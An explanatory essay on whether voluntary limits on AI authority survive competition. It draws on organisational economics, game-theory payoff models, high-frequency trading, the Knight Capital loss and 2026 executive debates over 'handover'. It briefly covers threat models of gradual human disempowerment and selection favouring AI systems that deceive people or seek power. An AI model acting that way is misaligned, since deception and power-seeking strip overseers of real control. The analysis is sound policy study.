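# Unilateral defection and the stability of voluntary limits on AI authority

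## What is a voluntary limit on AI authority, and what counts as defecting from it?

Organisations now use AI systems to write and run software, prepare payments, sort intelligence reports and steer machines. They must decide which of these things a system may do alone and which need a person's approval. A *voluntary limit on AI authority* is a restriction on what an AI system may do without a person's approval that a company, military or state accepts although no law requires it. For example, a bank might require an employee to approve every large payment, even when its software could judge the payment equally well.

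Limits like this take time and add to the wage bill, so an organisation that drops them may get ahead of one that keeps them. Two older fields help in judging whether the limits can last under that pressure: organisational economics, which studies who really decides inside a firm, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Limits on authority concern what people let an AI system decide once they have it. The better-known argument over *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of work on the most capable AI models, is a separate one about how strong AI becomes and how soon.

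### Capability and authority

*Authority* is the power to decide or act without a person having to approve first. *Capability* is what a system could do if nobody restricted it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature before starting. The paper, written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, describes a scheme for the company's AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) that scores capability and permission separately, on five levels each. Capability runs from a model that recognises patterns to a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from "hands on", where a person starts every task, to "mind off", where people only write policies in advance. An agent's capability limits how much permission it can have. Within that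 limit, managers pick a level by asking how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A command to a chemical plant, for example, can't be rolled back the way a change to a code repository can.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much an agent does alone, and that the agent's capability does not determine this choice. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each step has little autonomy. So a rise in capability does not by itself move any decision from people to machines. Somebody has to grant the authority or fail to guard it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can have more technical access than it is authorised to use, so a written restriction works only where procedures and technical controls enforce it.

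*Delegation* means giving an AI system authority that a person previously held, and it comes in degrees. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) represents it as a weight between zero and one. At zero, the organisation follows its own validated process; at one, it follows the AI's recommendation entirely; and in between, it blends the two. This makes breaches of a limit hard to identify. A company that raises its threshold for human approval from $50,000 to $55,000 has delegated slightly more, and it may take ten such steps without anyone identifying one of them as the breach.

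### Formal and real authority

A person can also hold the right to decide without deciding anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects whose merits neither knows. Each tries to learn them and succeeds with some probability. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she can still overrule the subordinate, but she would risk choosing a bad project. As long as his interests overlap with hers to some extent, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

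On this account, a manager who signs a hundred proposals but understands ten of them has made only ten of the decisions. In the model, signing the other ninety is her best move given what she knows, rather than negligence.

Aghion and Tirole list circumstances, including overload and urgency, that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays with the superior. Their equations also imply that a superior investigates less when the subordinate puts in more effort and when their aims are closer. They wrote about people, and an AI system has no career to advance, but the part of their model about the reviewer's attention still applies. The more reliable a system becomes, and the better it fits its owner's aims, the weaker the case for reading its proposals. Real authority can then pass to the system without anyone choosing to hand it over.

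*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the person needs competence and time.

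Organisations do not always know who held real authority before they adopted AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company that lets an AI agent pre-approve discounts. The agent follows the permissions in the company's software, but in practice staff rely on someone who has no formal power in that software. A limit that protects the official approver's signature would protect very little in such a company.

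Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation, which they call *contingent delegation*. The subordinate starts work without prior approval, and the superior can stop it later, at some loss. Much human supervision of AI works this way, with a person watching who can press a stop button. This is already delegation by the definition above, because nobody approves the work first. How much control the person keeps depends on how much would be lost by stopping the work and on whether they can stop it before the harm occurs.

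### Open and quiet defection

*Defection* means giving AI more authority than a shared limit allows, or more than a rival that is holding back gives it, to gain an advantage. An actor can defect openly, by publicly changing or abandoning the rule, or quietly, by keeping the rule formally in place while real authority passes to the AI.

Suppose two competing suppliers each require an employee to approve every payment above $50,000. One of them could defect openly by scrapping the requirement and advertising that it settles invoices in seconds. It could defect quietly by keeping the approval screen and sending one clerk 600 requests a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 48 seconds for each request, which is too short to open the invoice and compare it with the contract. The clerk approves nearly everything, the payments go out almost as fast as they would with no clerk, and an outsider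 who reads the company's policy finds nothing wrong with it.

A military limit might require a human decision before each strike. A commander who authorises a weapon to choose and attack targets without asking openly abandons that limit. A military can also abandon it quietly. An officer still confirms every target, but the list grows faster than anyone could check, and the officer sees the system's summary instead of the underlying images. Combat creates the urgency that Aghion and Tirole identify, so a military can reach this point without anyone planning to.

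For a state, the gravest example is human control of nuclear launch. Open defection would mean announcing a system that launches by itself once sensors indicate an attack. The most dangerous kind of quiet defection would be building such a system in secret while claiming that humans remain in control. In a milder form, the head of government still makes the final decision, but an AI system assesses the warning, drafts the options and recommends one, and the leader has a few minutes to disagree with an analysis that nobody in the room can check.

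These examples differ in *detection lag*, the time between a defection and its discovery by the others. The lag is short when an actor drops a rule in public, but it can last years when reviewers stop reading. Motive is also hard to see. A company that overloads its clerk because speed is profitable has defected, while one whose clerk has grown bored has let its limit decay. Competitors face the same faster rival in both cases and cannot easily tell which has happened.

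### Four terms from game theory

Game theorists call a set of choices an *equilibrium* if no actor gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good, and every actor may prefer a different outcome that none of them can bring about alone.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose each supplier expects to win customers by dropping its clerks if the other keeps them, and to lose customers by keeping its clerks if the other drops them. Both then drop their clerks. Neither gains an advantage, and both now risk making the large mistaken payments that the clerks used to catch.

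In an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, the best reply to restraint is instead restraint. Each supplier would rather keep its clerks as long as the other does, perhaps because a single automated disaster would cost more than the extra customers bring in. If one defects by delegating, the other still does best to delegate too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both keep their clerks and one in which both delegate, and which one they reach depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

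A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party prefers to keep even without outside enforcement. A promise of mutual restraint is self-enforcing in an assurance game if each side believes the other will keep it, but not in a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once. Which game describes AI authority depends on the size of the gains and losses, and may differ between authority over payments and authority over missiles. Quiet defection does damage in both games, since in a prisoner's dilemma it lets a party cheat unseen, and in an assurance game it weakens each side's belief that the other will keep the promise.

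### Why stability matters, and the dispute of November 2026

One plan for living with very capable AI is to build it and use it widely but keep it away from critical decisions. This plan depends on companies and governments continuing to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of them would delegate those decisions to AI even if they all sincerely favoured human control, so wide support for human control is poor evidence that it will last.

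Some people in the industry already expect voluntary limits on AI authority to fail. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that AI companies share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a builder of AI at a large lab who did not want a benevolent AI to rule over people but could see no other outcome once superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, exists. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because betting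 on it has predicted success so well (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*, 2026).

These are impressions from within a small community, not measurements. But a shared belief that handover is inevitable could help bring it about, because in an assurance game, an actor who expects everyone else to delegate does best to delegate too.

People also disagree about which limits they want, and in November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies did so in public. After an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, made with the company's Claude model, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. He also accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating that path as inevitable (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).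 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a New York Times conference the same month that a gradual handover of society's future would be a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Mills (2026) reported the contrary view in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person can, refusing it control starts to look irrational, much as insisting on human drivers would if driverless cars were plainly safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions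 over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His remark about weapons describes holding back for as long as the other side does, which is the kind of conditional restraint an assurance game rewards.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He argued that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amodei's examples of tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei called his view of these "mixed", and said that using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems may need limits.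 Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works for the extreme cases but helps less with those in between, which voluntary limits mostly concern. A system could pay an invoice, confirm a target or assess a missile warning from start to finish, and the last two tasks are also exercises of state power. AI can also hold authority without formally governing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand the financial and political systems around them. People would then keep formal authority over those systems but lose what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

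Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without substantially changing what their companies build.

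OpenAI followed on 30 November with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A laboratory could keep every model within such a capability limit and still let those models send payments or choose targets without anyone's approval. Wang and Altman rejected handover in general terms, without naming the decisions that people should keep. Until rivals agree on a list of those decisions, they will have trouble telling a defector from a company that reserves different decisions for people.

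## How much does an actor gain by handing AI more authority than its rivals do?

Removing the need for human approval can make decisions faster and cheaper and let an organisation make many more of them. It can also change how rivals behave by binding the organisation to a course of action. These gains vary enormously. In some kinds of financial trading, a firm that kept human approval would earn nothing, while in much office work it would lose a few dollars per decision.

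### Speed, cost, scale and commitment

Suppose a supplier's software takes one minute to check an invoice and a clerk then takes four minutes to approve it. Dropping the clerk's approval makes the process five times as fast. In general, if the software takes time *a* and the reviewer takes time *h*, dropping the review multiplies speed by 1 + *h*/*a*. Now suppose the software becomes ten times faster and takes six seconds. A supplier that keeps its clerk goes from 5 minutes per invoice to 4.1, while a rival without a clerk goes from one minute to six seconds and is now 41 times as fast as the supplier. The same limit therefore puts a supplier further behind such a rival each time the AI gets faster.

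The first supplier could process as many invoices as it liked by hiring more clerks, though each invoice would still wait four minutes for approval. At $30 an hour, each approval would cost $2 in wages, or $2 million for a million invoices. For most invoices, the wages matter more than the wait.

An actor that gives AI more authority can make decisions that wouldn't be worth making if each one needed a person. A bank, for example, could reconsider the terms of every small loan every night, which no staff of loan officers could do. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) expect firms that offload decisions to AI to compete with one another at machine speed and scale, which they call "synthetic competition". Their two cases are an Israeli start-up that aims to run itself and an imagined AI-driven version of the airline Ryanair, so the paper illustrates the gain but does not measure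 it.

A commitment can help the party that makes it by changing how its rival acts. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to change its mind, for example by sending an agent with instructions that the party itself would not follow. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applied this idea to owners who hire managers. In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them $40 a unit to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold. If both owners maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns $400.

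Now one owner hands the decision to a manager or a program, with the instruction to treat each unit as costing only $28. The delegating firm makes 28 units, more than its owner would have chosen, and the rival does best to cut back to 16. The delegating firm earns $448 and the rival earns $256. If the second owner copies the instruction, each firm makes 24 units and earns $288. The two owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on how the firms compete. Where firms set prices for products that differ, Fershtman and Judd found that owners weaken their managers' incentives instead, which softens the competition.

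Commitment also requires the rival to know about the instruction and believe that the owner won't override it, so an approval step would destroy the gain. An actor that wants commitment therefore has a reason to defect openly. Speed and savings are worth just as much when a firm delegates in secret, so an actor that wants those can defect quietly.

### The race in electronic trading

Economists have measured the gain from speed most closely in financial markets, where computers have replaced most of the people who once traded on exchange floors. Many trading programs are far simpler than current AI systems, but they buy and sell without anyone approving each trade.

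When the price of a share-index future moves in Chicago, the price of a fund that tracks the same index should move too. For an instant, an offer still stands at the old price, and the first program to reach it makes a nearly certain profit. Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, or sniping. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) followed one such pair of products. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet its profitability stayed constant, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. After six years of getting faster, firms were still competing for the same profit, about $75 million a year on that pair alone. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so a firm that required human approval would have missed a typical opportunity even in 2005.

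Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they could see the losers too. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth about £2, or roughly £1,100 a day for the average share. But races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and they estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

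Six firms won 82% of the races, largely at the expense of slower traders. Other investors also pay, because anyone who offers to trade must charge a little more to cover the risk of sniping. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut investors' cost of trading on demand by 17%.

Aquilina and colleagues note that the move to electronic markets made trading cheaper for investors, with most of the drop in costs coming in the early years. The later contest over microseconds mainly decided which firm got the money. A firm profits from both kinds of gain, so it has little reason to care which one it is getting when it decides whether to delegate.

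### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed also increases the damage from mistakes. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a technician who copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the function that signalled to this routine that an order was complete, without retesting the routine. When the market opened, the eighth server began filling 212 customer orders, with no signal to stop it once they were complete. It made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second, and the loss was equivalent to about $10 million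 for each of those minutes.

Knight did have people watching. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. Senior employees saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits that applied, and fell behind when volume was high. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, and the firm ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation lets a superior stop work already under way, but this gives little control when each minute of hesitation costs $10 million.

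A second technician checking the installation might have caught the mistake, but Knight had no rule requiring one. An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have limited the damage. *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and listed the missing safeguards, including automatic controls on orders and better procedures for testing code and responding to incidents. The SEC did not ask for people to approve individual trades. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, within a year of the accident, and the industry kept trading by machine.

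### What speed bumps and batch auctions changed

Some exchanges have tried to reduce the reward for being first without changing the programs' authority. A *speed bump* is a short, deliberate delay in handling orders. The American exchange IEX introduced a 350-microsecond speed bump in 2016. If every order waits equally long, the fastest firm still arrives first. An asymmetric bump instead delays the firms trying to trade on an outdated offer and lets the firm that made the offer withdraw it at once.

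In a laboratory experiment reviewed by Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, asymmetric speed bumps reduced participants' spending on speed by 20%, while symmetric ones had no effect. No comparable figure exists for real markets, partly because outsiders can't easily observe what firms spend on speed, as *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) explains. The review found that trading costs usually decrease on an exchange that adopts a bump, but that evidence for the market as a whole is inconclusive. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that after the German exchange Eurex introduced an asymmetric bump for options in 2019, trading conditions improved both there and on the competing exchange.

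A *batch auction* goes further. The exchange collects orders for a short period and matches them together, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, explain the benefit using *N* equally fast traders. In a continuous market, one trader tries to withdraw an outdated offer while the other *N* − 1 try to trade on it, and the exchange handles their messages one at a time. The offer's owner is too late with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 80% of the time with five traders. An auction gives the owner time to correct the price.

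Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Using Korean shares as a comparison, Indriawan and colleagues found that losses to better-informed or faster traders rose after the switch. Overall trading costs also rose, except in less active shares, where other savings offset the larger losses. Citadel Securities, a trading firm with a commercial interest in the answer, reported in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, that costs fell. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, which makes any single estimate less certain. Trading volume rose in both analyses.

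That increase helps explain why few exchanges have slowed their markets. Exchanges are best placed to end the race, but they earn fees on volume, much of which comes from fast traders. They also sell fast connections and data, and Budish, Lee and Shim show in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that income from these sales can keep an inefficient design in place. A company that charges for AI agents by usage similarly benefits when its customers delegate more decisions.

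### Software and business strategy

Programming provides a recent example of the gain outside finance. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it translated Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one language to another in 11 days. The original was about 535,000 lines long. To read that much code in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours every day. The work could not have gone that fast if a person had had to approve each line.

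Translating a program is unusually well suited to this approach, because the old program shows what the new one should do and automated tests can compare them. The project also had no matched team doing the same work with full human review, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from dropping the review or how many extra errors got through. The Knight case leaves a similar gap in estimating losses, because we know how much one failure cost but not how often such failures happen.

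Companies have given AI less authority over strategy, the choice of what business to be in and how to compete. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* reports no AI system in use that does this from start to finish, and models an industry where every firm has such a system. Each system picks a business model from a vast catalogue, observes the result and updates its forecasts. Eventually the forecasts for the strategies in use become almost perfectly accurate, and the systems stop trying others, even though better ones may remain in the catalogue. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, because nothing that happens contradicts the forecasts. Profits can stay high, leaving managers little reason to step in.

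The gain over rivals may disappear once everyone has delegated, but on this account the delegation can persist anyway. The proof assumes that each system starts with the correct theory among those it considers and that the market's underlying behaviour never changes, though few real industries are so steady. *AI as Strategist*, another theoretical paper, concludes that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, presumably because people follow good advice without being ordered to. A firm could then gain most of the benefit of delegation while its managers still sign every decision, which would make defection harder to see.

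### Does competition select for delegation?

Several writers conclude from gains like these that competition will remove human approval from most important decisions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Branwen also expected systems that act to become more capable, since they can choose what data to gather and learn from the results.

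Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recast the argument in terms of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and some variants spreading more successfully than others. AI development meets these conditions because companies build many systems, base new ones on old ones and keep what sells. Hendrycks expects competing companies and militaries to favour systems that take over more human roles, and worries that the same process could favour systems that deceive people or seek power.

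*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to whole societies. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, that need weakens, and institutions that keep people involved for their own sake fall behind those that don't. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

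In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to have commercial reasons for keeping control of AI, because a poorly controlled system makes mistakes that cost its owner customers and money. They expect regulation to add to these reasons. The history of self-driving cars supports their view. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its permits to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

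But Waymo's cars have no driver either. The company succeeded by delegating carefully, and a rival that kept a driver in every car would have had to pay their wages. Commercial liability is therefore a good reply to the claim that competition favours reckless delegation. It is a weaker reply to Branwen, because once a system is reliable enough, the same concern for profit favours removing the person. Trading also stayed automated after Knight's loss, when the regulator asked for better machine controls and trading did not return to the floor.

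### When the errors cost more than the gain

A simple inequality shows when each side is right. A profit-seeking organisation drops its review when

*s* + *r* > *b* × *q* × *L*

Here *s* is the saving per decision and *r* is the business the organisation takes from rivals by being faster or cheaper. On the other side, *q* is the chance that the review would have caught a serious error, *L* is the harm from that error, and *b* is the share of the harm the organisation pays for.

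If the clerk who costs $2 an invoice catches one $50,000 mistake in every 10,000 invoices, her work is worth $5 an invoice. A supplier that bears the whole loss and gains no business by dropping her will keep her, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. If customers bear four-fifths of the loss, her work saves the supplier only $1 an invoice, so it drops her. Knight paid for most of its own error, which is one reason its case became a warning to other brokers. The harm described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is at the other extreme. Nobody can sue a firm for the influence people lose when it makes them slightly less necessary to the economy, so *b* is close to zero and liability offers no protection.

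Errors must also show up soon enough to affect the decision. A supplier with 100 invoices a day handles about 6,000 in a quarter and has a 55% chance of making none of these mistakes in that time, so a manager whose bonus depends on quarterly results will probably be able to report a saving. Knight's defect caused no harm for seven years, so the firm had no losses to set against the money it saved by not testing old code.

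Rewards that depend on rank can outweigh both considerations. In a latency race, the first firm takes the whole prize, and a firm that arrives ten microseconds later gets nothing, however careful it was. Commanders who fear that a faster enemy will destroy them face a far more dangerous version of the same pressure. Even the invoice business can face some of it. Suppose the supplier that drops its clerk wins $4 of extra profit per invoice from a slower rival. It then gains $6 and loses $5 per invoice, so it drops her even though it pays for every mistake itself. If the rival does the same, the extra $4 disappears, and both suppliers are $3 an invoice worse off than when they had clerks. Neither can bring its clerk back alone without losing $4 an invoice to the other.

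## Is mutual restraint a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The two suppliers in the prisoner's dilemma each bore the losses from their own software's mistakes. But some mistakes would hurt a rival too. If one bank's AI agents set off a panic, depositors may also flee a rival bank where people still approve every transfer. A firm that fears a shared disaster has a selfish reason to limit its AI's authority. If the fear is strong enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and both firms can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so.

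### Two firms and a shared disaster

Suppose two competing firms each choose whether to let AI systems act without human approval. If both hold back, each earns 10. If only one delegates, it gains *g* and its restrained rival loses *l*. If both delegate, neither is ahead, so these gains and losses cancel. Delegation also creates a risk of a disaster that costs each firm *L*, whichever of them causes it. The probability of disaster is *p* if one firm delegates and *q* if both do. (*L* and *q* have new meanings here.)

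A firm that expects its rival to hold back can earn 10 by doing the same, or 10 + *g* − *pL* on average by delegating. It does better to hold back if

*pL* > *g*

A firm that expects its rival to delegate earns 10 − *l* − *pL* by holding back and 10 − *qL* by delegating too. It does better to hold back if

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *l*

Once the rival has delegated, holding back prevents only the risk that a second delegator would add, which is why *q* − *p* appears here instead of *q*.

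In the table, *g* is 4, *l* is 6 and *L* is 100, while the risk varies. Mutual restraint earns each firm 10 in every row.

| Risk if one delegates (*p*) | Risk if both delegate (*q*) | Lone delegator earns | Lone restrainer earns | Each earns if both delegate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 12 | 2 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 8% | 9 | −1 | 2 | Assurance game |
| 5% | 15% | 9 | −1 | −5 | Restraint always better |
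| 2% | 10% | 12 | 2 | 0 | Chicken |

With risks of 2% and 3%, a firm gets 12 instead of 10 by delegating when its rival holds back, and 7 instead of 2 by delegating when its rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and get 7, although both would get 10 if they held back. With risks of 5% and 8%, delegating alone brings in only 9, so a firm holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it doesn't, it still delegates, because it expects to get 2 instead of −1.

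If two delegators are much more dangerous than one, with a risk of 5% for one and 15% for two, a firm holds back even if its rival has delegated. Holding back is then *dominant*, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. If the risks are 2% and 10%, each firm would like to be the only one that delegates. This is the game of *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One firm delegates and earns 12, while the other holds back and earns 2, because it would earn nothing if it also delegated.

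A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain. If *g* is 40 instead of 4, *p* must exceed 40% before a firm will hold back against a restrained rival. The threshold depends on the size of the prize relative to the disaster, so with *g* at 40 and *L* at 1,000 it falls back to 4%.

The model assumes that all the benefits of delegation cancel when both firms delegate. In practice, both might keep some benefits, such as lower wage bills. If each kept a saving of 4, mutual delegation would earn them 11 each at risks of 2% and 3%, and they would have no reason to want an agreement.

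### How much trust an assurance game needs

In the assurance game, both firms prefer mutual restraint, worth 10 to each, to mutual delegation, worth 2 to each, but they may still delegate. Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. A firm expects 10*t* − (1 − *t*) if it holds back and 9*t* + 2(1 − *t*) if it delegates, so it holds back only if *t* exceeds 75%. Two firms that each thought the other 70% likely to hold back would both delegate.

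The trust required depends heavily on how much a firm loses by restraining itself alone. If that loss, *l*, is 60 instead of 6, each firm must be more than 98% sure that the other will restrain itself, and very few competitors are that sure of each other. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, because *l* does not appear in the condition *pL* > *g*. A firm that was certain of its rival would therefore have no more reason to defect than before.

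The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, a firm may be able to end the problem by showing its rival that it has kept its human approvers. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival learns from the same evidence only that it can safely take customers, and restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for delegating. Repeated dealings can supply that penalty if each firm can detect what the other does.

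### Disagreement about the risk

Nobody knows *p* or *q* because disasters on this scale have no precedent, so each firm acts on its own estimates. Suppose a cautious firm estimates *p* at 5% and *q* at 8%, while a confident rival estimates them at 2% and 3%. The confident firm will delegate whatever the cautious one does. The cautious firm can predict this, and its best response is to delegate too. By its own estimate, it gets a payoff of 2 instead of 10 because the firms disagree about the risks. The same thing can happen if both firms are cautious but one wrongly believes the other is confident.

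The true risk determines the firms' payoffs but affects their choices only through their beliefs. If the true risks are 5% and 8% and both firms believe they are 2% and 3%, both delegate, each expecting a payoff of 7 but getting 2 on average. Credible evidence of danger could turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any change in the technology, but both firms must believe the evidence and each must know that the other believes it.

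*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar calculation for the race to build superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible even by the lab leaders' own estimates.

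That conclusion is premature. An executive who says 10% may mean the chance of an AI catastrophe regardless of who builds it. In the two-firm model, *p* is the risk that one firm creates by going ahead while its rival holds back, and an executive who thinks his own company is the careful one may put *p* much lower. Leaders may also value winning more than the post assumes. One reader replied that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less for ever.

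### What changes with more than two firms

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. Someone who contributes to a shared good bears the whole burden of their contribution but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share usually shrinks as the group grows. Olson concluded that large groups need compulsion or rewards reserved for contributors. A small group may manage without either, particularly if one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone.

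Adding competitors can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if every firm in an industry delegates, and each firm contributes an equal share of it. With two firms, each adds five percentage points by delegating, which raises its own expected losses by 5. That is more than the 4 it would gain by delegating alone, so the firms are in an assurance game. With three firms, each adds only 3.3 points, so a firm gains by delegating even if the others hold back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

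Thomas Schelling studied choices like this in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Professional hockey players knew that helmets prevented serious head injuries, but most played without one. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling defined *k* as the smallest number of people who, by restraining themselves together, would be better off than if nobody did, even if everyone else carried on as before.

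Suppose an industry has 20 firms, and each one that delegates adds half a percentage point to the risk. Each percentage point costs every firm 1 unit, and a restrained firm loses 6 units of business as long as any competitor delegates. If all 20 delegate, each earns nothing on average. If 12 hold back, the lower risk saves each of them 6 units, which only offsets their lost business. If 13 hold back, each of them gains 0.5 units, so *k* is 13. If the total risk from all firms delegating stayed the same, *k* would be 4 in an industry of five firms and 61 in an industry of 100.

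Such a coalition would be fragile. Each of its 13 members earns 0.5, while the seven firms outside earn at least 6.5 because they benefit from the lower risk without losing any business. A member that left would add 0.5 to its expected losses but recover the 6 it had been giving up. To hold together, the coalition would need a binding contract or some way to punish members that left.

Unequal firms may find restraint easier. If one company's systems accounted for seven of the ten points of risk, it would save 7 by holding back and lose 6 in business, so it would hold back even if nobody followed, and *k* would be one. Olson observed that in such groups the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the burden, while smaller members benefit without contributing their share.

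Group size matters less for incentives if each firm's contribution to the risk doesn't shrink as others enter. A firm that always adds five percentage points to the risk has the same reason to hold back in an industry of 20 as in an industry of two. But in a larger industry, it is harder to trust that everyone else will hold back. If each of a firm's 19 competitors is 95% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 38%.

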